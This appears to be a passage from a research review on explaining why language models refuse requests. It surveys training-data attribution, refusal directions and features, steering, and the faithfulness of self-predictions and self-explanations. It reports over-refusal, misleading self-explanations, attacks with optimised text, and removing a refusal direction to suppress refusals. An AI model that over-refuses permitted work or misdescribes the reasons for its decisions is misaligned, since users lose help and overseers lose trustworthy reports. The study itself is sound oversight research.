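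The researchers first studied two models that had learned to write insecure code and then begun to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. They compared the gradients of 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure code examples with those of the harmful answers. In the Mistral model, a randomly chosen insecure example scored higher than a randomly chosen secure one 86.5% of the time (an AUC of 0.865). In the Qwen model the figure was 60.4%, where chance would give 50%. The method can therefore link behaviour to training data on a different subject, but it did so much better in the Mistral model than in the Qwen model.

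The researchers then tested the method by retraining. From Tulu 3, a popular fine-tuning set, they removed the 20% of examples whose gradients best matched unsafe responses, and called the remainder SafeTulu. They trained three small models on each version, with three random seeds, and attacked them by adding specially optimised text to harmful requests. The attack succeeded less often against the models trained on SafeTulu:

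| Model | All of Tulu 3 | 20% removed by an AI judge | SafeTulu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 47.3% | 37% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38% | 39% | 30% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48% | 46% | 41% |

SafeTulu also did better than removing 20% of the training data at random, so a smaller training set does not explain the improvement. This is stronger evidence of a causal effect than the detection tests, but it concerns about 188,000 examples as a group. All the gradients came from a separate Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters, so the scores don't describe how any of the three tested models learned.

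The removed examples often contained arithmetic told as a story or failed attempts to run code. Reddy and colleagues call these patterns suggestive and do not claim they cause the damage.

### Connecting training examples to internal features

A list of influential examples does not show what a model learned from them. In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) tried to show this for refusals in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They used a sparse autoencoder, which separates a model's activations into features that people can often label. From its 12,288 features, they kept 75 whose average activation differed noticeably between harmful and harmless prompts.

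They then built a surrogate, a much simpler model that predicts refusals from those features. Its formula is

W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ XᵀY

where X holds the 75 feature activations for each test prompt, and Y the log-probability that the model's response begins with "I can't". λ is a penalty that keeps the weights small, and I is the identity matrix. W contains one weight per feature. A positive weight means that the feature predicts refusal once the other features are taken into account, and a negative weight means that it predicts compliance.

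Next they took 200 training pairs, half of them harmful requests with refusals and half harmless requests with answers. For each pair they trained the model for one step and estimated how the surrogate's weights would change:

ΔW ≈ U⁻¹ (ΔXᵀY + XᵀΔY − ΔU W)

Here U is XᵀX + λI, and each Δ is a change caused by the training step. The formula separates two ways a pair can change the surrogate. The pair may change how the model represents the test prompts (ΔX), or how likely the model is to refuse prompts whose representations stay the same (ΔY).

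One pair contained the request "Compose a story about murdering a warthog" and a refusal. Training on it strengthened the link between refusal and a feature for violent scenes, as one would expect. It also strengthened the link between refusal and a feature for religious and ethnic groups, and moved a feature for copyright permissions towards compliance. Training on another pair, which contained a refusal of a sexual question, mainly moved a feature for ordinary information requests towards refusal. An overseer could reasonably suspect that training on this pair causes over-refusal.

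How far to trust such findings depends on the surrogate, which imitates the model poorly:

| Test prompts | Surrogate's accuracy | Always guessing the commoner outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful and harmless | 69.6% | 68.0% |
| Harmful only | 67.3% | 62.6% |
| Harmful only, with equal numbers refused and answered | 63.9% | 50.0% |

The individual weights can also mislead. In the second of these tests, the largest positive weight belonged to a feature for general informational requests, although the model refused less often when that feature was active. Habibi and colleagues attribute this to the fitting procedure, which used the feature to offset large negative weights elsewhere. A negative weight on the feature for religious and ethnic groups was more informative, because it reflected a real gap in the model's safety behaviour. The model refused only 32% of the 50 prompts that activated this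 feature most, compared with 43% of prompts overall.

Finally, the researchers used the method to choose which training pairs to remove, retrained the model, and had an AI judge assess its responses to 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. The counts below are calculated from the reported accuracy and precision.

| Model | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
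| Before fine-tuning | 74 | 4 | 85.0% |
| All 200 pairs | 97 | 38 | 79.5% |
| Pairs removed automatically | 96 | 36 | 80.0% |
| Pairs removed after human review | 96 | 28 | 84.0% |

Human-reviewed removal raised accuracy by 4.5 points (nine responses out of 200) over training on all 200 pairs, almost entirely by reducing over-refusal, but accuracy stayed slightly below the original model's. On a second measure, based on the probability of "I can't" across 5,000 prompts, the human-reviewed version did best, scoring 0.867 compared with 0.843 for training on all the pairs and 0.812 before fine-tuning. Each result comes from a single training run, and the researchers did not test removing the same number of pairs at random. Removing any refusals from such a small set might have reduced over-refusal. Automatic removal achieved little, so the method currently seems more useful for choosing which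 pairs a person should inspect than for choosing which to delete.

### General tendencies and single verdicts

Training-example attribution is better suited to explaining a disposition, such as a tendency to refuse questions about overdoses, than to explaining a single verdict. If a model answers the nurse when a hospital deploys it but refuses her when it works as a coding assistant, the verdicts differ because of the setting, since the same training produced both. Training examples may still explain why the model learned to treat the two settings differently.

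Attribution accuracy also depends on which responses are being traced. In their main tests, Jiao and colleagues represented unsafe behaviour with 10 to 30 prompts and reference answers from each dataset. When they replaced those answers with unsafe responses written by the small model being tested, Pythia-1B, LESS's detection score fell from 1.00 to 0.002 on one dataset and from 0.72 to 0.006 on another. They suggest that a model's own responses give noisy gradients. This is a serious problem for explaining actual verdicts, because those are the model's own responses. The RepT results show that tracing individual prompts can work, but every prompt in that test closely matched a block of planted examples.

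Planted training examples are easy to find because they resemble one another and have a large, concentrated effect. A judgment that weighs several considerations may depend on many examples with small effects, including ones about medicine, self-harm, professional claims and unverifiable statements. Suppose 10,000 examples each raise the probability of refusing the nurse by 0.005 percentage points. Together they raise it by 50 points, but removing 30 of them would lower it by only 0.15 points. Even with 1,000 sampled responses, chance typically moves the measured refusal rate by about 1.6 points, so retraining without those 30 would probably show no detectable effect. Removing all 10,000 would have a visible effect, but an explanation that listed them all would be too long for an overseer to read.

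Some patterns of judgment may still have identifiable sources. The LoRIF study by Li and colleagues found one training example that two influence methods ranked first for many sensitive requests to OLMo-3-7B. In it, a user asks for a discriminatory monologue set in an alternate reality, and the assistant considers the safety concerns, adds a disclaimer and complies. The example apparently influenced responses to requests on quite different subjects, including verbal abuse and a case of legal negligence. The researchers suggest that the model had learned to add a disclaimer and comply whenever a request raised concerns. They did not run the obvious test of rewriting the example and retraining the model.

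These experiments do not separate rule-following decisions from multi-step judgments. In the nearest comparison, Habibi and colleagues calculated influence scores both for telling harmful prompts from harmless ones and for deciding which harmful prompts to refuse. The average scores of refusal pairs and compliance pairs differed by 0.72 standard deviations for the broad distinction, but by only 0.08 to 0.25 for the finer one. This could mean that finer decisions are harder to trace to one kind of training example, but the surrogate for the broad distinction was barely better than guessing, and a model could also make the finer decisions using simple shortcuts.

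## Internal features tested by intervention

Training examples can help explain how a model acquired a tendency to refuse, but not what it computed in response to a particular request. That computation takes place in the model's activations. Each layer represents each token as a list of numbers, often thousands of them. A single number rarely has a clear meaning, so researchers look for patterns across many.

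The simplest pattern is a direction. In a model with only two activations per token, the activations might average (5, 2) on requests the model refuses and (1, 2) on requests it answers. The difference, (4, 0), gives a refusal direction in which only the first activation matters. A new request with activations (4, 7) scores 4 along this direction, closer to the refused average of 5 than to the answered average of 1. A probe is similar, but it learns from labelled examples which weighted combination of activations best separates the two groups.

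### Presence, control and use

Suppose a pattern for violence is active when a model refuses the Python question. An overseer who cites that pattern as the reason could be making any of three claims:

- Presence: the pattern tends to be active on requests that the model refuses.
- Control: changing the pattern changes the response. Researchers call such changes steering.
- Use: the pattern's ordinary activity helps to produce the refusal.

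An internal pattern faithfully explains a model's decision only if the model uses it to make that decision, and the pattern's presence is weak evidence of use. Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a probe on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B to separate harmful from harmless requests. The probe labelled 97% of new, openly harmful requests as harmful. It also labelled 97% of a set of disguised harmful requests as harmful, although the model had answered all of them. The activations contained information about harm, but it did not lead to a refusal. For the same reason, a probe that predicts refusals before a model writes any reasoning does not establish what causes them.

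### From one refusal direction to several

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024) reported that one direction controls refusal in a range of models. Removing it suppressed refusals, and adding it produced them. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) notes that Arditi and colleagues selected the direction by intervention, not only by how well it separated refused requests from answered ones.

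*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) repeated the experiment and found that removing the direction cut refusals of harmful requests from 68% to 20%. In the model's activations, harmless requests that it wrongly refused overlapped with requests that it answered, rather than with harmful requests that it refused. A direction fitted to correct refusals may therefore reveal little about over-refusal.

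Later work found more than one direction. According to Che and Li (2026) in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) identified cones of directions that control refusal, and Joad and colleagues (2026) found distinct directions that gave similar trade-offs between refusal and over-refusal. If many directions can produce a refusal, a successful intervention on one does not show that the model ordinarily uses it.

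Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately, with harmfulness at the last token of the request and refusal at a later point, according to *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*. A model that answers a harmful request may have failed to represent the harm, in which case it needs better safety data. Or it may have represented the harm without acting on it, in which case the link between harmfulness and refusal needs repair. Over-refusals could be diagnosed the same way. If the harm signal is strong on the Python question, the model has probably misread "kill", and if it is weak, something else is causing the refusal.

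The separation between harm and refusal directions depends on how researchers fit them. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) compared the two in GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The harm direction had a similarity of 0.16 to a refusal direction taken from later in the processing. When both directions came from the end of the request and from overlapping sets of prompts, the similarity was 0.98, so the two labels described nearly the same direction.

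### Sparse autoencoders and automatic labels

A direction gives one overall score, without showing which idea in the request raised it. A sparse autoencoder, like the one that Habibi and colleagues used, can provide that detail. It is a separate network that learns to rebuild a list of activations h from a large dictionary of features:

h ≈ Σ a_f d_f

Here d_f is the fixed direction of feature f, and a_f is how active the feature is, which is never negative. "Sparse" means only a few features are active at once. A language model names most features by reading the passages where each is most active and summarising what they share.

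Yeo and colleagues used this method on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each of seven categories of harmful request, they searched for the features that most influenced refusal. Seven features in Gemma and ten in Llama appeared in every category, and the researchers called these refusal features. They called the others harm features because these were specific to certain categories and seemed to represent subjects such as violence or drugs.

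Suppressing the harm features lowered the activity of the refusal features by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama. Suppressing 100 times as many randomly chosen features lowered it by only 5% and 19%. This is good evidence that harmful subjects activate a more general refusal mechanism. In Llama, however, suppressing the harm features alone left most refusals in place, so the model could reach the same decision in other ways.

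The refusal features also predicted the model's behaviour better than the full set of activations did. A probe restricted to them correctly classified 66% of the disguised requests as ones Llama would answer, compared with 3% for the probe described earlier.

In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025) searched the same two model families for sets of features that, when removed together, made a model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. Removing the same number of randomly chosen active features almost never had this effect. Some of the features they found had labels about harm or violence, but most had labels about programming or punctuation, so an overseer who looked only for harm-related labels would have missed them.

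A feature's label and its effect can differ because the label summarises the text that activates the feature, while the effect depends on how later layers use it. The labels also come from general text, not specifically from requests to an assistant. A feature labelled as punctuation may carry more information than its label suggests. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that features for harmful requests were often active on the line breaks after a request in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku.

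Prakash and colleagues also assigned features to kinds of harm based on which prompts activated them. Three people then assigned the same features using the features' labels and example passages. Their majority choice matched the activation-based assignment 13% of the time. Neither assignment measures a causal effect, so the low agreement doesn't show which was wrong, but it is a reason to distrust a feature's name until an intervention supports it.

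Many features that seemed critical for a prompt were inactive on it, including 77 of 110 in Llama. They mattered because some of them became active once the researchers suppressed others. Removal is therefore an unreliable test of whether a model uses a feature, since a feature can help cause a refusal even if removing it changes nothing because a backup takes over. Similarly, deleting an influential training example may have no effect when other examples have the same influence.

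### An attribution graph of a refusal

An attribution graph shows how much each active feature contributes to later ones on a single prompt. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) build these graphs by first replacing the parts of a network that process each token separately with features that are easier to interpret. If a feature has an activity of 3 and its connection to a later feature has a weight of 0.5, it contributes 1.5 to that feature's input.

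Lindsey and colleagues applied the method to a request to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia. Claude 3.5 Haiku refuses because mixing the two creates a toxic gas, but it will write an advertisement for either product alone. In the graph, features for the individual words activate features for the danger of mixing them, which activate features for a harmful request. Those activate refusal features, which make the model begin its reply with "I", as in "I apologize".

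The researchers then suppressed groups of features in the model itself. As *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports, the results mostly fitted the graph:

- Without the features for the danger of mixing, the model wrote the advertisement, though it eventually added a warning.
- Without the features for a harmful request, it wrote a public safety warning instead of an advertisement. It no longer refused immediately, but it still used the fact that the mixture is dangerous.
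- Without the features that recognise a conversation between a person and an assistant, it gave an immediate warning instead of its usual refusal.

This explanation is much more informative than a word score. Neither "bleach" nor "ammonia" is a reason to refuse by itself, and the graph shows the conclusion that connects them.

It is hard to give a single number for how much such a graph leaves out. In an 18-layer test model, the most accurate replacement predicted the same next token as the original on only 50% of a set of prompts that excluded easy cases. Graphs for individual prompts make up the difference with error terms, which nobody can interpret. Ameisen and colleagues also prune each graph to make it readable, which typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and reduces the explained behaviour by 20%. The method also takes the model's attention patterns as given, so it can follow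 information from one token to another but can't explain why the model moved it.

The missing attention patterns mattered in another Anthropic case, in which Haiku began to answer a disguised request for dangerous instructions, then refused after one sentence. Features marking the start of a new sentence helped to trigger the refusal, but they acted mainly through attention, so the graph did not contain the key mechanism. The graph also couldn't explain why the model hadn't refused sooner. A graph of active features does not show why others stayed inactive, which an overseer investigating a harmful answer would often need to know.

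Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published successful cases and say that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

### Steering does not prove a mechanism

The suppression experiments in these studies often push features to negative values, which the features never have on ordinary text. Che and Li argue that such large changes can activate processes the model doesn't normally use, so the experiments are evidence that changing these features can control the model's behavior, but not that the model normally uses them to produce it.

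They instead exchange a feature's values between natural requests. Suppose a model refuses 70% of one group of requests and 10% of a matched group, a difference of 60 points. The researchers copy the feature's value from each request in the first group into its partner in the second. If refusals in the second group rise from 10% to 40%, the feature reproduces 30 of the 60 points, a sufficiency of 0.5. They also copy values the other way. If refusals in the first group fall only from 70% to 64%, the swap removes 6 of the 60 points, a fraction of 0.1. The feature would then be able to produce half the difference, but the model would hardly depend on it at that location.

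Che and Li mainly tested knowledge abstention, where a model declines to answer because it doesn't know something. An earlier study had found a feature in Gemma 2 2B that responds to unfamiliar people, films and places. Strong steering with this feature raised abstention from 33% to 79%. But setting it near the top of its natural range, at the name of the person or thing, raised abstention by just 1.5 points, which could be chance. The exchange tests gave these results:

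| Representation | Model | Copying in | Removing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features for singular and plural subjects | Pythia-70M | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Direction for known and unknown names | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.89 | 0.07 |
| Direction for known and unknown names | Gemma 2 2B | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| Single feature for unknown names | Gemma 2 2B | 0.12 | 0.07 |

The grammar features pass both tests, so the standard can be met. The Llama direction is nearly sufficient, but removing it has little effect, possibly because later parts of the network compensate. To allow for this, Che and Li also disrupted an earlier layer and then restored the direction, which recovered only 26% of the lost effect.

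A refusal direction, fitted using the method of Arditi and colleagues, did better than the single feature. Setting it to its average value for refused prompts raised refusals by 29 points, so it can cause refusals at values that occur naturally. Removing its usual contribution at one location lowered refusals by 6 points, while removing the direction throughout the network lowered them by 45. The direction seems to affect refusals, but a reading at one location captures only part of a process that may extend across many locations. Che and Li included this test as a control and did not calculate what share of the natural difference the direction explains.

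### When the cause is an opening phrase

Many of these experiments use the first word of a response as a proxy for the decision. For instance, Anthropic's graph of the bleach request explains why the model began with "I". Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, found that the first word can be a poor proxy. The paper's main experiments used Qwen3-1.7B, a small model that often declined questions about recent events with a phrase such as "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023".

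Several sparse autoencoder features were associated with these refusals, including ones for hedging, politeness and apology. Only one, tied to the opening word "As", had a causal effect on them. Strengthening it made the model begin with typical refusal words on all 30 test questions it had answered wrongly. The apology feature was active on 97% of refusals, but strengthening it never produced an apologetic opening.

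Only about a third of the openings that Kazei forced in this way led to refusals. In the rest, the model answered, for instance by continuing "As of 2024" with a supposed fact. Inserting the opening words directly, without changing any activations, produced refusals at about the same rate. The feature therefore seems to control how the response begins, while the words already written and the facts available to the model affect what follows.

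The result may not extend to refusals of harmful requests or to larger models. Even in Gemma 2 2B, a very strong push along the model's own refusal direction produced complete refusals on 87% of the questions, though more ordinary pushes did so on only 30% to 40%. The result still gives overseers a reason to check whole responses before accepting that a feature explains a refusal.

### Decisions with intermediate conclusions

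For one-step refusals, where a request openly concerns a harmful subject, interventions fairly consistently indicate that features for the subject activate more general refusal features, which make a refusal more likely. The evidence is weaker on whether a particular feature was necessary, because other parts of the model can take over its role and interventions can be unnaturally large.

The bleach case requires an extra step, since the model has to infer that two harmless products are dangerous together. Other Anthropic graphs show similar intermediate conclusions on topics unrelated to safety. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Haiku activated features for Texas before answering "Austin". When the researchers replaced these with features for California, it answered "Sacramento". The graph also contained a direct route from Dallas to Austin, so the model was using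 a shortcut alongside the two-step inference.

A medical case is closer to a judgment. Given a pregnant patient with high blood pressure and abdominal pain, Haiku suggested asking about visual disturbances. Features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, were active although the prompt did not contain the term. When the researchers suppressed these features, Haiku instead suggested asking about decreased appetite, which fits a different diagnosis. In a harder case involving possible heart disease, the researchers could not tell whether the model was comparing how likely two diagnoses were.

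Reblitz-Richardson provides the most relevant test of refusals. The study identified directions in OLMo-3-7B that distinguish moral from neutral text, then exchanged activations along them between 42 pairs of matched requests. It measured the effect on the model's internal signals for moral judgment and for refusal, as a share of the effect of exchanging everything:

| Moral directions exchanged | Moral judgment | Refusal |
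|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| 16 | 0.66 | 0.24 |

Exchanging more moral content had a larger effect on judgment, but the effect on refusal levelled off at about a quarter. Exchanging a single harm direction had a similar effect on refusal, 0.33. OLMo's refusals therefore seem to depend mainly on a narrow signal of harm, even though the model also represents a fuller moral assessment. A self-report of careful moral weighing would accurately describe something the model can do, but perhaps not what caused the refusal.

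The comparison is uncertain because a 95% interval for a related measure of the gap between judgment and refusal included zero (−0.07 to 0.39). OLMo also refused only about 17% of the most severe requests, so the test used internal signals instead of actual refusals.

The result also does not hold for every model. In Llama-3.1-8B, a comparable exchange gave 0.85 for refusal and 0.79 for judgment, so refusal appeared to draw on broad moral content. In GPT-OSS-20B, supplying reasoning text that argued for refusing made the model refuse all seven harmless requests tested, and text arguing against refusing reversed 6 of 10 refusals. Activations from before the reasoning starts therefore cannot fully explain the decision in such a model.

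Even Llama's reliance on broad moral content is not evidence that it reached separate conclusions and weighed them. No experiment described here traces a refusal through an inferred intent, a comparison of harms and benefits, or a conflict between rules. For the nurse's question, a researcher would first have to find the internal features that represent how credible her claim is and how dangerous the information is. The researcher could then swap these features between matched requests, separately and together, to test whether the model's answer depends on both. The researcher would also have to rule out that the word "overdose" triggers the refusal directly.

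## Self-reports tested by predicting refusals

An overseer can get self-reports from a model without access to its training data or activations, and can test them as predictions. In the simplest test, the overseer asks the model whether it will refuse a request, sends it the request in a new conversation, and compares the response with the prediction.

### Predictions of refusal

Gondil (2026) ran this test on four models in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* The 300 requests covered ten sensitive topics, such as drugs and fraud, at five levels of harm. Each request also had two paraphrases, so every model received at least 900 prompts. For each prompt, the model predicted whether it would refuse, stated its confidence from 1 to 5 and rated the request's harmfulness.

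| Model | Accuracy, all prompts | Accuracy near the refusal boundary | d′ | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.7% | 78–79% | 3.25 | +0.33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93.0% | 75% | 3.51 | −0.42 |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.9% | 66–69% | 2.40 | +0.18 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 80.0% | 56–67% | 3.29 | −0.86 |

Requests near the boundary are those that a model refused in some wordings and answered in others. Each request had three wordings, of which usually one or two were refused, so always predicting the more common outcome for each request would be right about two-thirds of the time. Seeing the particular wording gave GPT-5.2 almost no improvement over that baseline, and Llama did no better. The Claude models did slightly better, but on only 32 to 38 requests each. Much of the drop in accuracy near the boundary therefore comes from inconsistent behaviour, which no self-report could fully predict.

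The last two columns separate two abilities that accuracy combines. Sensitivity, written d′, measures how well a model distinguishes the prompts it will refuse from those it will answer. The criterion, c, measures how readily it predicts a refusal:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of refusals that the model predicted, and F is the share of answered prompts for which it predicted a refusal. The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.98) is about 2.

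Suppose two models each refuse 100 prompts and answer 100. The first predicts a refusal for 84 of the prompts it refuses and 16 of those it answers, so its d′ is about 1 − (−1) = 2 and its c is 0. The second predicts a refusal for 98 of the prompts it refuses and 50 of those it answers, so its d′ is also about 2, but its c is about −1. The two models are about equally sensitive, but the first predicts correctly 84% of the time and the second 74%, because the second predicts refusals too readily.

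Llama 405B resembles the second model. It correctly predicted 99% of its responses to requests that it almost always refused, but only 69% of its responses to requests that it almost always answered. An overseer who knows about this bias toward predicting refusal can give less weight to those predictions. Low sensitivity is harder to correct for, because the predictions contain less information.

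Gondil proposes using the confidence ratings to decide which cases a person should review. Sonnet 4.5 gave its highest rating on 85% of prompts, and its predictions for those prompts were 98.3% accurate. Sending the other 15% to a reviewer would have caught roughly 26 of its 39 errors. The same procedure would fail with Llama, whose most confident predictions were only 76.3% accurate, worse than its average. GPT-5.2 was also overconfident, giving its highest rating to 80% of the predictions it got wrong.

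These results depend on what counts as a refusal. Gondil's main analysis counts partial refusals as refusals, such as when a model declines one part of a request and helps with another. When only full refusals count, GPT-5.2's accuracy falls to 56.8%, well below Llama's 79.7%. Gondil asked the models "Will you refuse to answer this request?" without defining refusal, so a model could have predicted its response exactly and still been marked wrong.

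A model could predict every refusal and still give the wrong reason for it. Predicting refusals might not even require self-knowledge, since another model could perhaps have made the same predictions from the requests alone, which Gondil did not test. Always predicting compliance would probably have been right at least two-thirds of the time, because two-thirds of the requests came from the three mildest levels and the models refused only 0.3% of requests at the third of these levels.

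The results by topic suggest that models may predict their refusals more accurately when they apply rules than when they make judgments. The Claude models were 99% to 100% accurate on hate speech, while accuracy on weapons ranged from 86% to 92% across the models. Gondil suggests that self-prediction works best where safety policies are explicit, and that weapons are harder because legitimate questions about history or chemistry overlap with dangerous ones. But GPT-5.2 did worst on hate speech, at 82%, and the study did not measure whether any model decided by rule or by judgment.

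### Stated rules

A general rule can be more useful to an overseer than a single prediction because it covers requests that nobody has tried. Models rarely give such a rule in ordinary refusals. Most of the reasons Li and colleagues collected were ethical, and an overseer can't tell from a reason such as "this could cause harm" whether the model would answer a reworded request.

Models can state rules when asked, but they don't always follow them. Llama-3.1-8B stated that it would not respond to requests that invoke stereotypes or discrimination, then agreed to argue that people should ignore non-Western thinkers. Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-CTRL*, trained the model to make its rules and responses agree. Their method has four steps:

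1. The model responds to a request, such as one for help in assessing university applicants.
2. In a separate conversation, it describes how it handles requests of that kind, including what it will not write. It produces eight candidate rules.
3. Eight jurors, all copies of the original model, judge whether the response follows each rule. Four apply a moral theory, such as utilitarianism, and four reject one. A rule's score is the average probability that the jurors give to "yes".
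4. Training makes rules that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. If three rules scored 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4, for example, the average would be 0.6 and only the first would become more likely.

The method can also keep the rule fixed and train the responses to follow it. The full objective combines the two:

L = λ L_behaviour + (1 − λ) L_explanation

Each L is a loss that falls as rules and responses agree more. Training changes only the rules when λ is 0, only the responses when λ is 1, and both when λ is 0.5.

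Pres and colleagues used another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to test the rules in two ways. In the first test, Gemini predicted Llama's responses to 400 borderline requests with and without the rules. These two sets of predictions give the normalized simulatability gain (NSG). In the second, Gemini wrote new requests that Llama would refuse or answer if it followed each rule, and the researchers checked Llama's responses.

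| What training changed | NSG | Llama refused when its rule implied refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.09 | 36% |
| Rules | 0.81 | 92% |
| Rules and responses | 0.66 | 91% |
| Responses | −0.29 | 62% |

Before training, the rules slightly lowered Gemini's accuracy. After training on the rules alone, they raised it from 73% to about 95%. Llama also answered 99% of the requests that its new rules implied it would answer.

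Training only the responses made the model safer but did not make its rules more informative. The success rate of attacks on HarmBench fell from 15% to 0.5%, while refusals of harmless chat messages rose from 1% to 10%. Gemini could now predict 78.5% of responses without seeing a rule, so the rules could improve its predictions less. The rules also remained vague.

The jump from 36% to 92% overstates the improvement, because some rules became accurate by becoming narrow. In one example, a user asked for a company policy that would give an AI assistant ultimate control over which projects came first. The original model wrote the policy, which contradicted its stated rule for requests about human control over AI. After training on rules alone, it still wrote the policy, but its rule for such requests now excluded only instructions for hacking credit card systems, suicide methods and physical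 harm. All eight jurors accepted this rule, despite instructions to reject any rule that did not address the request.

A rule like this is easy to satisfy because the requests it excludes are likely to be extreme, and most safety-trained models would refuse them anyway. The rule would also lead an observer to expect the model to comply with almost every borderline request. If the model did so, that expectation alone could produce a high NSG. The rule would correctly indicate that the model has few limits in this area, but it wouldn't explain any refusal that did occur there.

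Vague principles made consistency even easier to achieve. In early versions, the model often gave the same principle, "be safe", for every kind of request. Almost any response can be consistent with that principle if the judge and the model apply the same standard of safety. Pres and colleagues therefore asked for specific criteria and used jurors with conflicting moral views, who should disagree about a vague rule. They consider their biggest limitation to be that jurors judge whether a response satisfies a rule instead of predicting the response from the rule. They made this compromise because prediction gave too weak a signal.

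The method also needs examples of refusal. Qwen3-8B complied with most of the training requests, so a vague rule and a precise one fitted its behaviour equally well. Its rules agreed with its responses at a high rate from the start, and that rate rose further, but the rules became only slightly better at predicting its behaviour. An overseer should therefore ask which refusals a stated rule has been tested on, as well as how often the rule agrees with the model's responses.

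### Explanations of single answers

Users more often see an explanation of one particular answer than a rule describing a general tendency. The broadest test of such explanations is the February 2026 study by Mayne and colleagues, which covered 18 models and 7,000 pairs of related questions. Every model's explanations helped observers predict its other answers, with an NSG between 11% and 37%.

Self-reports kept their small advantage over explanations written by other models even when the other model was more capable. The advantage also appeared in the Gemma 3 models, which do not write out reasoning before they answer, so access to a private reasoning trace cannot fully explain it.

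However, between 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictor models made the wrong prediction after reading them. The rate was 13% to 15% for the smallest models and 6% to 9% for the most capable ones.

These results look more favourable than earlier findings, such as the bake-sale case from Matton and colleagues, in which explanations never cited the information about wealth that had changed the answers. The difference is partly due to what the studies measured. Many earlier tests planted a misleading cue in a question and checked whether the explanation mentioned its influence. Mayne and colleagues argue that such tests become less useful as models stop being misled by the cues. Their own test gives credit for any useful information in an explanation, so one that correctly cites a patient's chest pain but omits the influence of age could still raise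 the NSG.

The studies also covered different subjects. The bake-sale case depended on social identity, but in Mayne and colleagues' income-prediction task, misleading explanations were no more common when the two questions differed in sex, race or age. They were more common when the questions differed in education or occupation, which suggests that the models had trouble describing how they used relevant facts. On moral dilemmas, though, the average NSG was 6%, compared with 43% for predicting diabetes.

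None of the questions involved refusing a request. The moral dilemmas, which gave the worst results, are probably the closest comparison because they also require a model to weigh harms. Models may also have more incentive to misdescribe themselves when they refuse, because training rewards them for sounding responsible. Mayne and colleagues do not settle whether explanations remain as informative when a model has an incentive to hide its reasoning, and they caution that an average score may not be enough where safety is critical.

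### Edits that would change the answer

A more precise self-report names a change to the input that would produce a different answer, which the overseer can test by making that change. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (Madsen, Chandar and Reddy, 2024) illustrates the test with Llama 2, which had rejected a job applicant for a senior software position. When asked for a minimal edit to the résumé that would make it accept the applicant, the model replaced a biology degree with one in computer science. The researchers submitted the edited résumé in a new session, and the model accepted the applicant. The new session matters because in the original one the model might accept the applicant only because the user had asked for an edit with that result.

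The edits were unreliable in these older models. The largest Llama 2 model could make edits that changed its classification of film reviews, but not its answers on the other tasks. Madsen and colleagues concluded that faithfulness depended on the model, the task and the kind of explanation.

*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, which classified film reviews and judged whether one sentence follows from another. Larger models did better, and the share of edits that changed the model's answer rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling of model size. When the researchers first asked a model to identify the main reasons for its answer, its edits became smaller and overlapped more with passages that people had marked as relevant, but they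 changed the answer less often. The extra step therefore made the explanations more plausible but less faithful.

The test would be easy to apply to refusals. An overseer could ask the model for the smallest change to the nurse's request that would make it answer, then submit the new version in a separate conversation. But a successful edit would not prove what caused the original refusal. If the edit replaced "an overdose" with "the maximum safe dose", the nurse would be asking for different information, so even a model that weighs harms carefully might answer. A model could also find the edit from general knowledge of what AI systems refuse. Madsen and colleagues similarly acknowledge that a model could pass without any knowledge of itself if it imitates human behaviour well enough.

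A failed edit is even harder to interpret, because the model may lack information about what would change its answer, or it may have that information but not report it. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel et al., 2026) separates these possibilities in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. The researchers inserted a word or phrase into a question and recorded whether the answer changed. In their example, a model is asked why someone stayed late to finish a colleague's report, and it answers that the person wanted to help. When the researchers add "secretly", the answer changes to a wish to take credit. A faithful explanation of the new answer should mention the secrecy.

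Cheah and colleagues first trained the models on examples to predict whether an insertion would change their answers. The correlation between predicted and actual influence rose from near zero to more than 0.66, but the models were still poor at mentioning influential insertions when they explained their answers. Reinforcement learning that rewarded them for mentioning an insertion only if it had changed the answer raised the correlation between influence and mention to 0.66 on familiar tasks and 0.69 on new ones. The improvement transferred poorly between kinds of insertion. Training Llama on random words helped a little with phrases expressing a user's opinion, but not the reverse, and Qwen showed no such transfer. Training a model to admit one kind of influence therefore may not lead it to admit others.

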